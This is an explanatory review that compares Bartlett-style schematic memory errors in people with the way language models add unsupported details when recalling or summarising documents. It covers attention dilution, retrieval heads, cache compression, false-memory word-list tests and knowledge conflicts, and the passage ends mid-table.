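Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, simulated this account, using a language model to do the reconstructing. Their article, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, is about the human brain. On a long-standing view, the hippocampus, deep in the brain, quickly stores particular episodes, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, gradually learns general knowledge from them. In the simulation, Mistral 7B, a small language model from 2023, stands in for the neocortex, and a simpler network that retrieves stored patterns from partial cues stands in for the hippocampus.

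One program stores a story by first turning it into a gist vector, a list of numbers that represents the story's general meaning and takes up the space of a single token in the input to Mistral, a language model. It then splits the story into short phrases and measures how badly Mistral predicts each one from the gist vector. The simulated hippocampus keeps the gist vector and the exact wording of the few most surprising phrases, those Mistral predicted worst. For recall, Mistral receives both, along with the story's first line and a request to describe in detail what happened. This closely resembles Bartlett's account of recall, with the gist vector as the overall impression and the surprising phrases as the striking details.

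Spens and Burgess ran this on 500 very short everyday stories. In one, a girl visits an aquarium, and the surprising detail is that she naps on the way. Mistral's version kept the nap and added that the shark tank was her favourite part. In another, Jane oversleeps on the first day of a new job, arrives an hour late and makes a poor impression. Given only the gist vector, Mistral added that she couldn't find the office building and got lost. The simulated hippocampus retrieved its stored contents almost perfectly, so these errors came from compression and reconstruction, not later decay.

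The system recalled stories more accurately when it stored more. Recall was best when it kept the whole story, which took the most space, and worst when it stored nothing and invented a story from the first line. A gist vector stored with one or three details fell between these in both space and accuracy.

The second stage imitates consolidation, in which the brain replays stored episodes and the neocortex becomes able to recall them without the hippocampus. Spens and Burgess trained Mistral on its own reconstructions until it could roughly retell the stories from only their first lines. They call what it learned an "approximation of an approximation", because the training material already contained the errors of the first stage. They then trained it on new stories, 50 at a time, and its recall of the old ones got worse. In the later versions of Jane's story, the new job became a promotion,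 and eventually she was saving up to buy a house.

### "The War of the Ghosts" with five different priors

Spens and Burgess also tested the system on Bartlett's own story in two experiments. In the first, they stored only the gist vector, without surprising details, and then trained Mistral on the reconstruction. Mistral's versions were further from the original after this training than before. The result resembles the growing share of distortions that Bergman and Roediger found in people. Leaving out the surprising details made the distortions easier to see, but probably also made them larger than they would have been with the full system.

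The second experiment changed the prior. Spens and Burgess trained five copies of Mistral, each on 1,000 Wikipedia articles about a different topic: nature, health, sport, politics or the universe. They then trained every copy on the story and prompted it to continue from the opening words. In the sport copy's version, the men played a game of football, which Egulac won. In the health version, a doctor bandaged the wounded man and gave him something for the pain. A court acquitted the men in the politics version, they gathered fruits and berries in the nature version, and the universe version added a god who brought forth the sun, the moon and the stars.

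Spens and Burgess selected these examples, but they also sampled 100 versions of the story per topic and measured how similar the versions were in meaning to the background articles. The versions had shifted from the original toward the articles each copy was trained on. All five copies were trained on the same story in the same way, so the differences between them must come from the articles. Few human experiments on stories come close to this level of control, because researchers can't randomly assign the background that readers grow up with.

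However, Spens and Burgess trained the copies in the second experiment on the full original text, to separate the effect of consolidation from that of compression. The experiment shows that the prior determines which way errors go, but not that a compressed trace caused them. The first experiment did compress the story but did not vary the prior. Nobody weakened the trace in steps for each of the five copies, which would have tested both claims in Bartlett's account at once.

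The measure of intrusions is also crude. Spens and Burgess counted words that were not in the original story, so "boat" would count as much as "football". The number of new words rose with the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of each token. Some distortion remained even at a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, so chance cannot be the whole explanation.

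### How well the simulation matches people

Raykov and colleagues (2023) showed people videos that stopped before an event had finished or ran past its natural end. People often remembered the incomplete videos as if they had continued, and left out the extra part of the longer ones. Spens and Burgess made similar text stories by cutting some off early and adding material to others. They kept the two kinds equally long so that length could not explain a difference.

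Mistral's errors followed the same pattern before and after consolidation. One story broke off while Jake, who wanted to become a great guitarist, was playing at an audition. In Mistral's version, the band accepted him and he became a great guitarist. Because this simulation did use compressed traces, it is better evidence than the football match that a language model with a weak trace makes the same kinds of errors as people. It also shows that a prior can concern the shape of a story as well as its content, since the prior for both people and models is that an audition has an outcome.

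A further comparison is less convincing. Spens and Burgess took 2,779 written accounts of events from people's own lives, of which 1,319 had a second version from months later. They had another language model rate how concrete, detailed and specific the accounts were. The later versions scored lower than the earlier ones, and Mistral's versions scored lower than the original stories. People who had just heard a story retold it in more common words than the original, and so did Mistral. But almost any process that loses information will make a text less detailed, and Spens and Burgess note that someone with a perfect memory might still paraphrase in more familiar language.

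The simulation differs from human memory in other ways. Mistral forgot old stories faster than people do as it learned new ones. The system stored the same amount of detail for every story, whereas people presumably keep more of what matters to them. Although it stores the most surprising phrases, Spens and Burgess did not test how a detail's predictability affects whether it survives. Such a test would have been useful because Bartlett never settled which strange details should change and which should survive. Spens and Burgess suggest that moderately surprising details may survive least often, because they are too odd for the schema to supply but not odd enough for the hippocampus to store separately.

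Spens and Burgess claim that a network which learns to predict replayed experience, working together with a store of particular memories, is a good model of human remembering. They do not claim that language models mirror the brain. Their simulation shows that a language model with only a compressed trace can err much as Bartlett's readers did. However, they designed the system to work from such a trace, so the simulation gives no reason to think that a model summarising a document with the full text in its context window makes errors in the same way.

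### What a schematic account predicts

For a quantity, the formula for the estimate also gives the average error:

average error = (1 − w) × (prior mean − true value)

Four predictions follow from it, and they carry over to words with the odds in place of the average.

- **Direction:** errors point toward the prior. Someone who reads "60 minutes" and expects 30 should recall too short a meeting much more often than too long a one.
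- **Strength of the trace:** errors grow as the trace weakens, because a noisier trace lowers w.
- **Unfamiliarity:** errors grow with the distance between the text and the prior. With w at 0.5, the average error is 15 minutes for a 60-minute meeting and only 2.5 minutes for a 35-minute one.
- **Change of prior:** a different prior produces different errors, even if the text and the trace stay the same.

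The prediction about unfamiliarity is the least certain, because it assumes that the trace is equally good for familiar and unfamiliar material. If memory uses extra space for surprising details, as the system Spens and Burgess built does, w is higher for those details, and the strangest may survive best.

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, fitted the same weighted average to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models estimated quantities such as the ratio between the lengths of two lines or the duration of a conversation from its transcript. Their answers often shifted toward the middle of the range. This first pattern alone proves little because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a habit of giving middling answers would produce the same shift without any weighing of evidence.

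Ma and colleagues blurred the images to add noise, and gave the models a longer history of earlier trials to strengthen the prior. A model that weighs evidence as Bayes' rule requires should rely more on the prior in both cases. The more accurate models generally did, although a few inaccurate ones did too. Errors increased when the researchers supplied a misleading range of earlier values. The evidence for this kind of weighing was weaker with text than with images. A model that reads the text almost perfectly has little reason to shift its answers, and GPT-5 Mini, nearly perfect on text, hardly shifted its answers.

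*When Less is More* (2026) studies a task closer to document recall. One language model compressed a text into a small set of vectors, and another tried to rebuild it word for word. Some of the texts contained altered facts, such as Einstein being born in France, and the researchers checked whether the compressed version still led to the altered answer. With a mid-sized compressor from the Qwen family, it led to that answer 84% of the time when the text was 4 times as long as its compressed form, 83% at 16 times and 62% at 64 times. The decline fits the second prediction, though nearly all of it came between 16 and 64 times. The wrong answers to choose from were plausible ones from general knowledge, so a model that had lost the fact and guessed would also have seemed to follow its prior.

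The largest compressors did worse on altered facts than mid-sized ones, even where they reproduced the wording of the texts better. They also made schematic errors, such as replacing "blue-banded bee" with "honey bee". A larger model probably has a stronger prior about bees, which would fit the theory, but models of different sizes differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test.

A perfect trace has no noise, so w equals 1, the prior drops out and the average error is zero, however strong the prior or strange the text. The same holds for words once the evidence for "canoe" is overwhelming. But a language model with the whole document in its context window may still write that the board voted when the minutes mention no vote. In that case, either the model's working representation of the document is much noisier than the text in its window, or something other than a weak trace caused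 the error.

### Other explanations for the same errors

Gauld and Stephenson suspected that people deliberately filled gaps in their recall. A similar problem arises with language models, even if they have no intentions, because a request for a long or complete answer leaves little room for omissions. Spens and Burgess's simulation is open to this objection. They asked Mistral what happened "in detail", although in some runs it had only a gist vector to go on, and they did not encourage it to leave gaps. If the request caused the additions, they should largely disappear when a model is allowed to say it doesn't know. Some should remain if they came from the reconstruction itself, as distortions did in Bergman and Roediger's experiment a week after reading.

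The error may also be a misreading. If the minutes contain two dates and the summary attaches the wrong one to the timetable, the wrong date came from the document. People in Bartlett's experiment with faces sometimes made this kind of mistake, giving one man another man's pipe. *When Less is More* likewise distinguishes replacing facts with general knowledge from scrambling relations, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". Neither sentence is more typical than the other, so no schema explains the change.

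*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested models that transcribe text from images by altering the spelling of some words. The models often wrote the normal spelling, which is an error toward the prior. In other cases they wrote a different prominent word from the same document. Correction stopped abruptly between seven- and eight-letter words, apparently because the changes to longer words left too little for the model to recognise. The researchers think one mechanism causes both kinds of error, and that the prior can recover less when the alteration disrupts the model's internal representation of a word more. If they are right, a weaker trace does not always mean more schematic errors, because beyond some point too little of the trace is left for the schema to use.

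A language model can also produce an unsupported detail by chance, because it usually samples its tokens. Suppose it gives the right word a probability of 0.9 and a plausible wrong word 0.1. It writes the wrong word 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 19% at 1.5, and never at 0. Such errors will often look schematic, since the wrong words with any real chance of being sampled are mostly plausible. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect when the prior has made the wrong word more likely than the right one. If the right word, "canoe", has a probability of 0.34, the model writes "boat" 66% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 60% at 1.5, and always at 0. Lowering the temperature should therefore remove accidental errors and make schematic ones more consistent. In the results of Spens and Burgess, new words became rarer at low temperatures but did not disappear, which suggests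 that both kinds of error were present.

Habits of style are the hardest to tell apart from schemas because both are priors, one about how people write about events and the other about how the events usually go. A model that writes "voted" only because summaries of meetings usually contain the word has a habit of style, and it can make this error even when its trace of the minutes is strong. One could test for this by asking the same model, with the same minutes in front of it, whether they record a vote. If it correctly answers no but still writes "voted" in its summary, poor memory of the minutes is an unlikely cause. Asking for the summary in another form, such as a table of decisions and dates, would also help, since a change of format should affect a habit of style more than an expectation about school boards.

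## What a language model keeps of a document it has read

Bartlett's readers had forgotten most of the story by the time they wrote it down again. By contrast, most current language models use a kind of network called a transformer, which stores a record of every token of a document in its context window. The record of the first token is unchanged after 100,000 more tokens. This is the strongest objection to the comparison with Bartlett, because if nothing is lost, there should be no gaps for a schema to fill.

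The objection is right about what the model stores. But to write an accurate summary, the model also has to find the relevant part of the record and use it when choosing each word, and it can fail at either step.

### Keys and values

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In each layer, attention heads, often several dozen of them, bring in information from earlier tokens. A feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Researchers think these networks hold much of the model's general knowledge.

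Suppose the minutes of the school board say that the timetable starts in January. The model handles the date as follows:

1. In every layer, it computes keys and values for "January". A key determines which later searches will match the word, and a value holds the information that the word passes on.
2. The software stores them in what engineers call the key-value cache.
3. Once the model has written "the timetable starts in", each head computes a query from that position and compares it with the key of every token so far.
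4. The head mixes the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query well, and adds the result to the numbers from which the model predicts its next token.

For a query q, with k and v for the keys and values and d for the number of entries in a key, the head computes

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

weightⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ weightⱼ × vⱼ

The scores s can take any size, but the weights always add up to 1.

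In models of this kind, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so nothing the model reads or writes later changes the stored keys and values. They remain until the text leaves the window or the software discards them. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, they take up about 131,000 bytes per token, compared with about four for the English text itself.

But prior knowledge can shape the cache as the model builds it, even if nothing in the cache later decays. In the first layer, the keys and values depend only on the token and its position. In later layers, they also reflect how earlier layers have processed the token using the model's weights. The keys and values for "approved" may therefore already include something about how boards usually approve things. Bartlett's subjects similarly used prior knowledge to read the nearly illegible notice by the gate.

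### How attention can miss a detail

Because the weights add up to 1, every token in the window competes with all the others. Suppose that "January" scores 5 points above each of 100 other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 100) ≈ 148 / 248 ≈ 0.60

Most of what the head passes on comes from the right word. In a longer document the same lead is worth much less:

| Lead of the right token | Other tokens | Weight of the right token |
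|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 10,000 | 0.94 |

A larger lead makes up for the length. With 100 times as many competitors, the lead only has to rise from 5 to about 9.6 to keep the weight at 0.60. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the loss of focus in a crowded window "attentional dilution".

This describes a single idealised head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and one may pick up a detail that another misses. A low weight on the right token also need not prevent retrieval, since the values of thousands of irrelevant tokens may partly cancel out. But in real documents, some competing tokens are more relevant than others. If the window also contains last year's minutes, with a timetable that started in September, then "September" may match the query as well as "January" does. If both score 12 points above 10,000 other tokens, each gets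 a weight of about 0.49, so "September" takes more weight from "January" than the other 10,000 tokens do together.

Unlike forgetting, dilution depends on how much text competes for attention and is unaffected by the passage of time. It is also reversible, since a head that gives "January" a weight of 0.015 at one token may give it 0.94 at the next, with a more precise query. Similarly, a person may fail to find a name on a crowded page even though the name hasn't faded.

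### Finding details in long documents

The early evidence that models read long inputs unevenly is now mostly of historical interest. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues placed a document containing the answer at different positions among irrelevant documents. None of the models they tested used all positions equally well. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises the result by saying that models did worst when the document was in the middle and better when it was near the beginning or end.

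Models have since become very good at the simplest test of this kind, in which researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and ask about it. *SCOUT* (2026) calls the results of models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 near-perfect. But the question in these tests often shares words with the needle, which makes it easy to match the query to the key.

A benchmark called NoLiMa removes this help. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000, and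 Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. When the researchers changed how Qwen2.5-7B encodes the positions of tokens, its score at 32,000 tokens rose to 29.1%. The text was the same, so some of the errors must have come from how the model processed it. Length was only part of the difficulty, because both models failed most questions even at 4,000 tokens.

Larger and newer models lose less as the text gets longer. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested how well models reason about networks of linked items scattered through inputs of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash's fell from 71% to 60%, a decline too small to rule out chance. Both made many mistakes at every length. Similarly, in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading closed models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 did quite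 well on several existing tests with long inputs, but all models did much worse when the researchers made the questions harder.

The rest of the text can also affect performance. In *UNREAL* (2026), a search system picked out passages that were relevant to the question but did not contain the answer. These hurt performance on NoLiMa more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as the researchers added more. The arithmetic would lead one to expect this, because such passages match the query nearly as well as the passage with the answer does.

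All of these tests measure whether a model can find something that is in the document. The invented vote in the school board example is a different problem, because the minutes never state that no vote took place. Even if the model attended perfectly to every word, it would find nothing that contradicts "voted". It would have to detect that no passage mentions a vote and leave the vote out for that reason.

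*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) comes closer to this problem, since some of its questions concern people or things that do not appear in the documents. When the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, median accuracy across 26 models fell by 10.4 percentage points, and most of the models made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the questions about absent people or things with the shorter text and 12% with the longer one, while Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 42% to 54%. So a model can add more as its text gets longer, even with the whole text available, much as Bartlett's account predicts for a weaker memory trace. But longer documents also contain more near matches, and a model that mistakes a similar name for the one in the question has misread the text. The scores do not separate such mistakes from answers drawn from general knowledge.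 The large differences between models also suggest that training strongly influences whether a model answers that it found nothing.

### Where the added details come from

By looking inside open models and switching parts of them off, researchers have identified a group of parts called retrieval heads, which copy words from the input into the answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) count a head as retrieving at a given token if it attends most strongly to a word in the needle (the passage the model has to find in a longer text) and the model then writes that word. On average, 13 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B did this at each token, but the set kept changing, and 238 heads did it at least once.

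Lin and colleagues then ran the model twice for every token, first to find which heads were retrieving and again with those heads switched off. Switching off 20 of them cut accuracy from 100% to zero. Switching off 20 random heads, or the 20 that retrieve most often on average, reduced accuracy much less. The result is partly true by definition, because they had picked the heads that were copying the right word at that moment. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used a fixed set of 87 retrieval heads in another open model, OLMo-2. Switching them off also cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 other heads at random did not reduce it at all. In these experiments the models still had the whole text in their context windows but could no longer report a sentence from it.

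The models in those experiments failed because researchers had damaged them. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked at errors that Llama-2-7B made by itself when it answered questions about documents, summarised news or described data. They computed two scores for each answer:

- **Use of the text:** how close in meaning the model's words are to the parts of the document that a head attends to most.
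- **Use of stored knowledge:** how much a feed-forward network changes the model's provisional prediction of the next word.

Answers with unsupported or contradictory content had lower scores for use of the text in 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads. They also had higher scores for use of stored knowledge, especially in the later layers. In the minutes example, the model might begin to predict "approved" from the text, and a late feed-forward network might then add evidence for "voted".

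Surprisingly, the heads attended to the correct passage in 77.5% of the faulty cases, and the model lost the information afterwards. If this is typical, failed searches, and therefore dilution, explain only a minority of these errors. The result calls for caution, both because a head can attend to the right passage and still take the wrong word from it, and because Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the passage could reveal a conflict with the answer. That test suits contradictions better than additions such as an unrecorded vote.

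To test whether these parts cause errors, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten. Each change lowered the probability of correct answers more than the same change to comparable parts nearby. They plot these effects but don't state their size. The two scores together could tell faulty answers from sound ones fairly well, with an accuracy measure (AUC) of about 0.75 for this model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But multiplying an output by ten is a drastic change, so the test shows that too much stored knowledge can spoil an answer, not that the ordinary amount caused the original errors.

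Later research suggests the same. Shi, Xie and colleagues found in *CoDA* that faulty and accurate words begin to differ in the middle and later layers, where attention to the document weakens. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to keep answers faithful by suppressing feed-forward networks that are important for stored knowledge.

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes what looks very much like a schema at work. The researchers used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, and found one in Llama-3.1-8B that becomes active just before unsupported numbers and dates, for instance on the word "of" in "at the age of". The phrase needs a number, and the model supplies one whether or not the document gives an age. Changing the feature's strength changed what the model wrote. This case study covered only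 a few examples, and other features became active only during or after the invented detail, too late to prevent it. The case study also leaves open whether the model expects people in such texts to have a stated age or has only started a phrase that it cannot finish without one.

### Text and stored knowledge use the same parts

Several experiments show that the work is far from cleanly divided between attention heads that supply the document and feed-forward networks that supply the schema. If it were, Bartlett's two ingredients would have separate places in the network, and one could measure how much each contributed to an error.

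In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) studied reports in which two small Llama models had to cite a numbered source for each statement. Strong feed-forward activity marked the correct citations, although Sun's result suggests that it should mark the wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues think that stored knowledge can help a model confirm what it has read. The two results may be compatible, since a model could not have learned the citation numbers from training. Sun and colleagues also measured how far a feed-forward network changed the predicted words, while Dassen and colleagues measured only the overall size of its output. Even so, a strong contribution from stored knowledge is evidently not in itself a sign of error.

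The heads have no fixed role either. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave the small model Gemma-2b false statements about capital cities and switched off one head at a time. When the false claim was a single sentence, removing a certain head raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.13, but when a whole paragraph supported the claim, removing it lowered the probability by 0.17. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way. The effect of combining interventions was also unpredictable. With a full paragraph, intervening on the three best parts raised the probability of the answer learned in training from 0.03 to 0.24, but intervening on the ten best raised it only to 0.14.

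Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, shifted a model's overall balance between copying and recall instead of changing single heads. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between relevant and irrelevant documents, then added this difference to its activity at various strengths. A strength of 3 made models copy from a text they would have ignored, while making them ignore a text and answer from stored knowledge took a strength of 30 in the opposite direction. Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Copying did take a smaller change, but on one test it succeeded less often. The smaller change made Gemma2-2B copy in at most 34% of cases, while the larger one returned it to its stored answer in up to 66%. The models had only one or two billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

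Some of the model parts that researchers link to copying have little effect on it. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) switched off 12 neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5 that seemed to hold back copying. This changed 0.4% of the answers that had come from stored knowledge to the document's answer, while switching off random neurons changed 0.2%.

In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) give the best account so far of how the two sources interact. They gave models that can process images a false written statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the tower either by name or with a picture. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the answer it had learned in training 2% of the time if the question named the building and 83% of the time if it used a picture, although the same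 false statement was in its context window in both cases.

To find out why, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the tokens of the name from attending to the statement. The models shifted strongly toward the learned answer. When they blocked attention again but restored the feed-forward outputs from an undisturbed run, most of the shift disappeared. Attention to the statement had apparently suppressed the feed-forward networks' usual recall. This may help explain why current models nearly always follow a single document that contradicts what they learned, a result Jeripity Venkata reported in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026).

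With pictures, blocking attention made little difference. The models recognise what is in a picture only in later layers, after the early feed-forward networks have supplied their stored information about it. When the researchers copied the better-recognised version of the picture from a later layer back into the first, the models gave the learned answer less often. The largest Gemma model they tested showed hardly any difference between names and pictures, but the larger models from two other families still showed one. Here the model answered from stored knowledge because it connected the question with the document too late, even though its record of the document was intact.

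### When a model does lose the text

Some systems do work from something like a fading trace. The clearest case is a model with a running state of fixed size, such as Mamba, which appeared in 2023. It does not keep a key and a value for every token. Instead it updates one set of numbers as it reads, roughly according to

new state = a × old state + information from the current token

If a is 0.999, 37% of a token's original contribution remains after 1,000 further tokens, and less than 1% after 5,000. Actual models adjust a as they read, so they can keep some information for much longer. But the state cannot grow with the document, and Colaco and Lahjouji's lower bound on errors for compressed memories applies to it. Some newer models combine layers of this kind with ordinary attention, so they have an exact record as well as a fading one.

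A transformer can also lose part of its cache. At 131,000 bytes per token, the keys and values for 100,000 tokens take up about 13 gigabytes, so engineers have good reason to shrink the cache. Lin and colleagues list several methods for doing this, such as H2O and SnapKV. Many of them keep the tokens that have received the most attention and discard others. If "January" received little attention during reading, the software may delete its keys and values before anyone asks about the date. That leaves a gap, which the model could fill with a plausible month from general knowledge.

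Other tools shorten the text before the model reads it. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* includes results for one of them, LLMLingua-2, which deletes words it rates less important. On a question-answering task with 4,000 tokens of text, the same Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% with the full text and 56.2% with the shortened text. This fits the idea that errors increase as the trace gets weaker, although the scores do not show whether the wrong answers were typical ones. Compaction can remove detail from long conversations in a similar way.

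Many products give the model only excerpts that a search system selects from a larger collection. In *UNREAL*, models that read selected excerpts did better than models that read everything, presumably because there was less to distract them. But the search can miss the passage that matters. Du gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?", when the answer is in a log from two sessions earlier that hardly resembles the question. The model never receives the log, so it lacks the answer just as it would if it had read the log and forgotten it.

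Finally, developers can train a document into a model's weights instead of putting it in the context window. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that this preserves the high-level meaning but loses a lot of detail. This arrangement is the most similar of them all to the strict version of Bartlett's theory, which has no separate memory traces.

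### The schema and the trace inside the network

The model's weights are a fairly good counterpart to the schema, because they affect how the model reads as well as what it writes. But the knowledge in them isn't stored in one place. The feed-forward networks supply much of it, but they also contribute when the model is right, and many attention heads use both the text and stored knowledge.

The keys and values are a trace of the kind that Bartlett officially rejected, and a much better one than even his unofficial theory allowed. While the whole document is in the model's context window, this trace does not undergo the fading that most later schema theorists rely on. But the model may draw weakly on the document when it produces one word and strongly when it produces the next. Bartlett's experiments with briefly shown pictures are therefore a better comparison than his experiments with stories,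 although his subjects saw each picture for only a fraction of a second and the model can look back at the text before every word.

This also limits what one can learn by asking a model directly whether the minutes record a vote. A correct answer shows that the model's record of the minutes was intact, but the model may still have read that record badly while writing "voted", because a direct question gives the attention heads a much better query than the middle of a sentence does.

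Once the model has written "voted", it stores keys and values for that word, which last as long as those for the minutes. The model can use them when writing the rest of the summary, so it may later write that the vote was unanimous. The people in Kay's experiment likewise kept repeating their own early mistakes.

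## Controlled tests for intrusions in language models

When a summary of real minutes includes a vote that the minutes do not mention, it is hard to tell whether the error came from the model's general knowledge of meetings or from misreading the text. Researchers have more control when they write the test material themselves. They can give a model a list of words with one obvious word missing, or a sentence that contradicts a well-known fact, and know in advance which wrong answer its general knowledge would favour.

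### Word lists

The psychologist James Deese published the best-known test of this kind in 1959, and Roediger and Kathleen McDermott developed it in 1995. People study lists of about 15 words, each with a missing critical lure, such as "sleep" for "bed" and "dream". They then see single words and say whether each was on a list. Some are studied words, some are lures, and some are other words that nobody studied. The last group is a necessary control, because a person who says yes too readily will accept lures without any false memory of them. The size of the effect is therefore

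false recognition = share of lures accepted − share of other unstudied words accepted

When people try to remember a list of words, they sometimes accept a lure, a word that fits the list but wasn't on it. Psychologists often explain this by saying that people remember the gist of a list better than its exact words. On that explanation, an accepted lure is a very small schematic intrusion.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave the test to six open models. The first message contained 12 lists, and each of the next 168 messages asked about one word. In an earlier experiment they cite for comparison, people accepted 70% of the lures. The larger model from each of the three families they tested accepted about 1% at most. Qwen2 7B, a small model, accepted 32% of the lures but also 33% of the unrelated words, so it was bad at the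 task in general rather than especially prone to accepting lures.

Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that models falsely remember words much as people do. They had GPT-4.1 study 120 words from eight lists and then judge 48 test words. It recognised every studied word, whether or not it had to solve arithmetic problems first, and accepted 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. It is hard to call this result human-like, because the two rates differ by only six percentage points and the test had only eight lures from the studied lists, so 11.4% is about one lure per test.

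In *The Price of Meaning* (2026), Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues compared several kinds of memory on 24 published word lists. Qwen2.5-7B, with the list in its context window, accepted no lures. A vector store, the kind of memory behind many search systems, accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). For this test, the store held only a vector for each word's meaning, and it accepted a test word if that word's vector was close enough to the average of the list's vectors.

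| Experiment | System | Lures accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2 72B | 0–1% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 0% |
| de Langis and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 32% | 33% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11% | 5% |
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% |
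| Ray Barman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | not given |
| Ray Barman and colleagues | Vector store | 58% | 0% |

The results for language models differ much less than the conclusions drawn from them. Some of the remaining variation is probably due to chance. Llama 3 8B accepted none of the eight lures in one experiment, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B accepted 7% in another. A model that accepts 7% of lures would reject all eight in more than half of such tests. The prompts also differed. Ray Barman and colleagues put one list in the prompt and asked about a word, while de Langis and colleagues made the model search 12 lists over a long conversation.

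The large gap is between the vector store and everything else, and it comes from what each system can consult. A language model with the list in its window can check whether the word "sleep" is there. The vector store cannot, because "sleep" is related to all the words on the list and its vector lies among theirs. Suppose the lure's vector is exactly the average of three studied words, which score 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for closeness. With the simple scores that such stores use, the lure then scores 0.90, and any threshold low enough to admit all three words admits the lure too. Ray Barman and colleagues prove a more general version:

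score of lure ≥ lowest score of a studied word − δ

δ is the distance between the lure's vector and the nearest weighted average of the studied words' vectors. The paper reports that δ was small enough for all 24 lures. Yet the store rejected ten of them, so at that threshold it presumably rejected some studied words as well.

In a companion paper, *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026), the same group set the 58.3% beside a human rate of about 55% and stressed that they had tuned nothing to get it. The match is probably a coincidence. The rate depends on the threshold, which they put at a level where no unrelated word passed, and which they report as 0.82 in one paper and 0.864 in the other. A second store with different vectors accepted only 5 of the 24 lures. The human figure isn't fixed either, as the 70% that de Langis and colleagues cite shows. (The group declares a financial interest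 in a company, Dynamis Labs.)

People in these experiments cannot look back at the list, so they are more like the vector store than like a language model. If the experimenter left the list on the table, people would presumably accept very few lures. The results therefore fit the claim that a weak trace causes this type of error, but they are not strong evidence for it because they come from comparing two different systems, not stronger and weaker traces in the same system. The test is also easier than writing a summary, since a direct question gives the model a better query.

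Cao and colleagues found far more false recognition in another experiment, where general knowledge could not have caused it. They invented codes for objects and locations, gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs, and then asked about those pairs and 980 false ones that recombined the same codes. The model accepted 17% of the false pairs when each code appeared in only one pair, and 53% when each appeared in 20. Even then, it still accepted nearly all the real pairs. The false acceptance rate rose from 13% near the start of the test to 65% near the end, as questions and answers filled the context window.

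The model evidently recognised the parts of a pair but did not keep track of which parts belonged together. A summary that credits one committee with another's decision may contain the same type of error. This error can occur without a schema, and on these figures it is a bigger problem for GPT-4.1 than the lures are.

### When the text contradicts what the model knows

In a knowledge conflict, the text in the context window contradicts what the model learned in training. If the model still answers from its training, its answer has shifted toward its prior knowledge, as a person's recall does in a schematic intrusion.

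Jeripity Venkata placed a single false sentence before each of 450 questions, most of which asked who directed or wrote something. In another condition, the model first answered the question from its own knowledge and then saw the false sentence, presented as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, it also received an instruction about which source to trust. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer from the text.

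| Model | Text alone | After answering first | Told to use only the text | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
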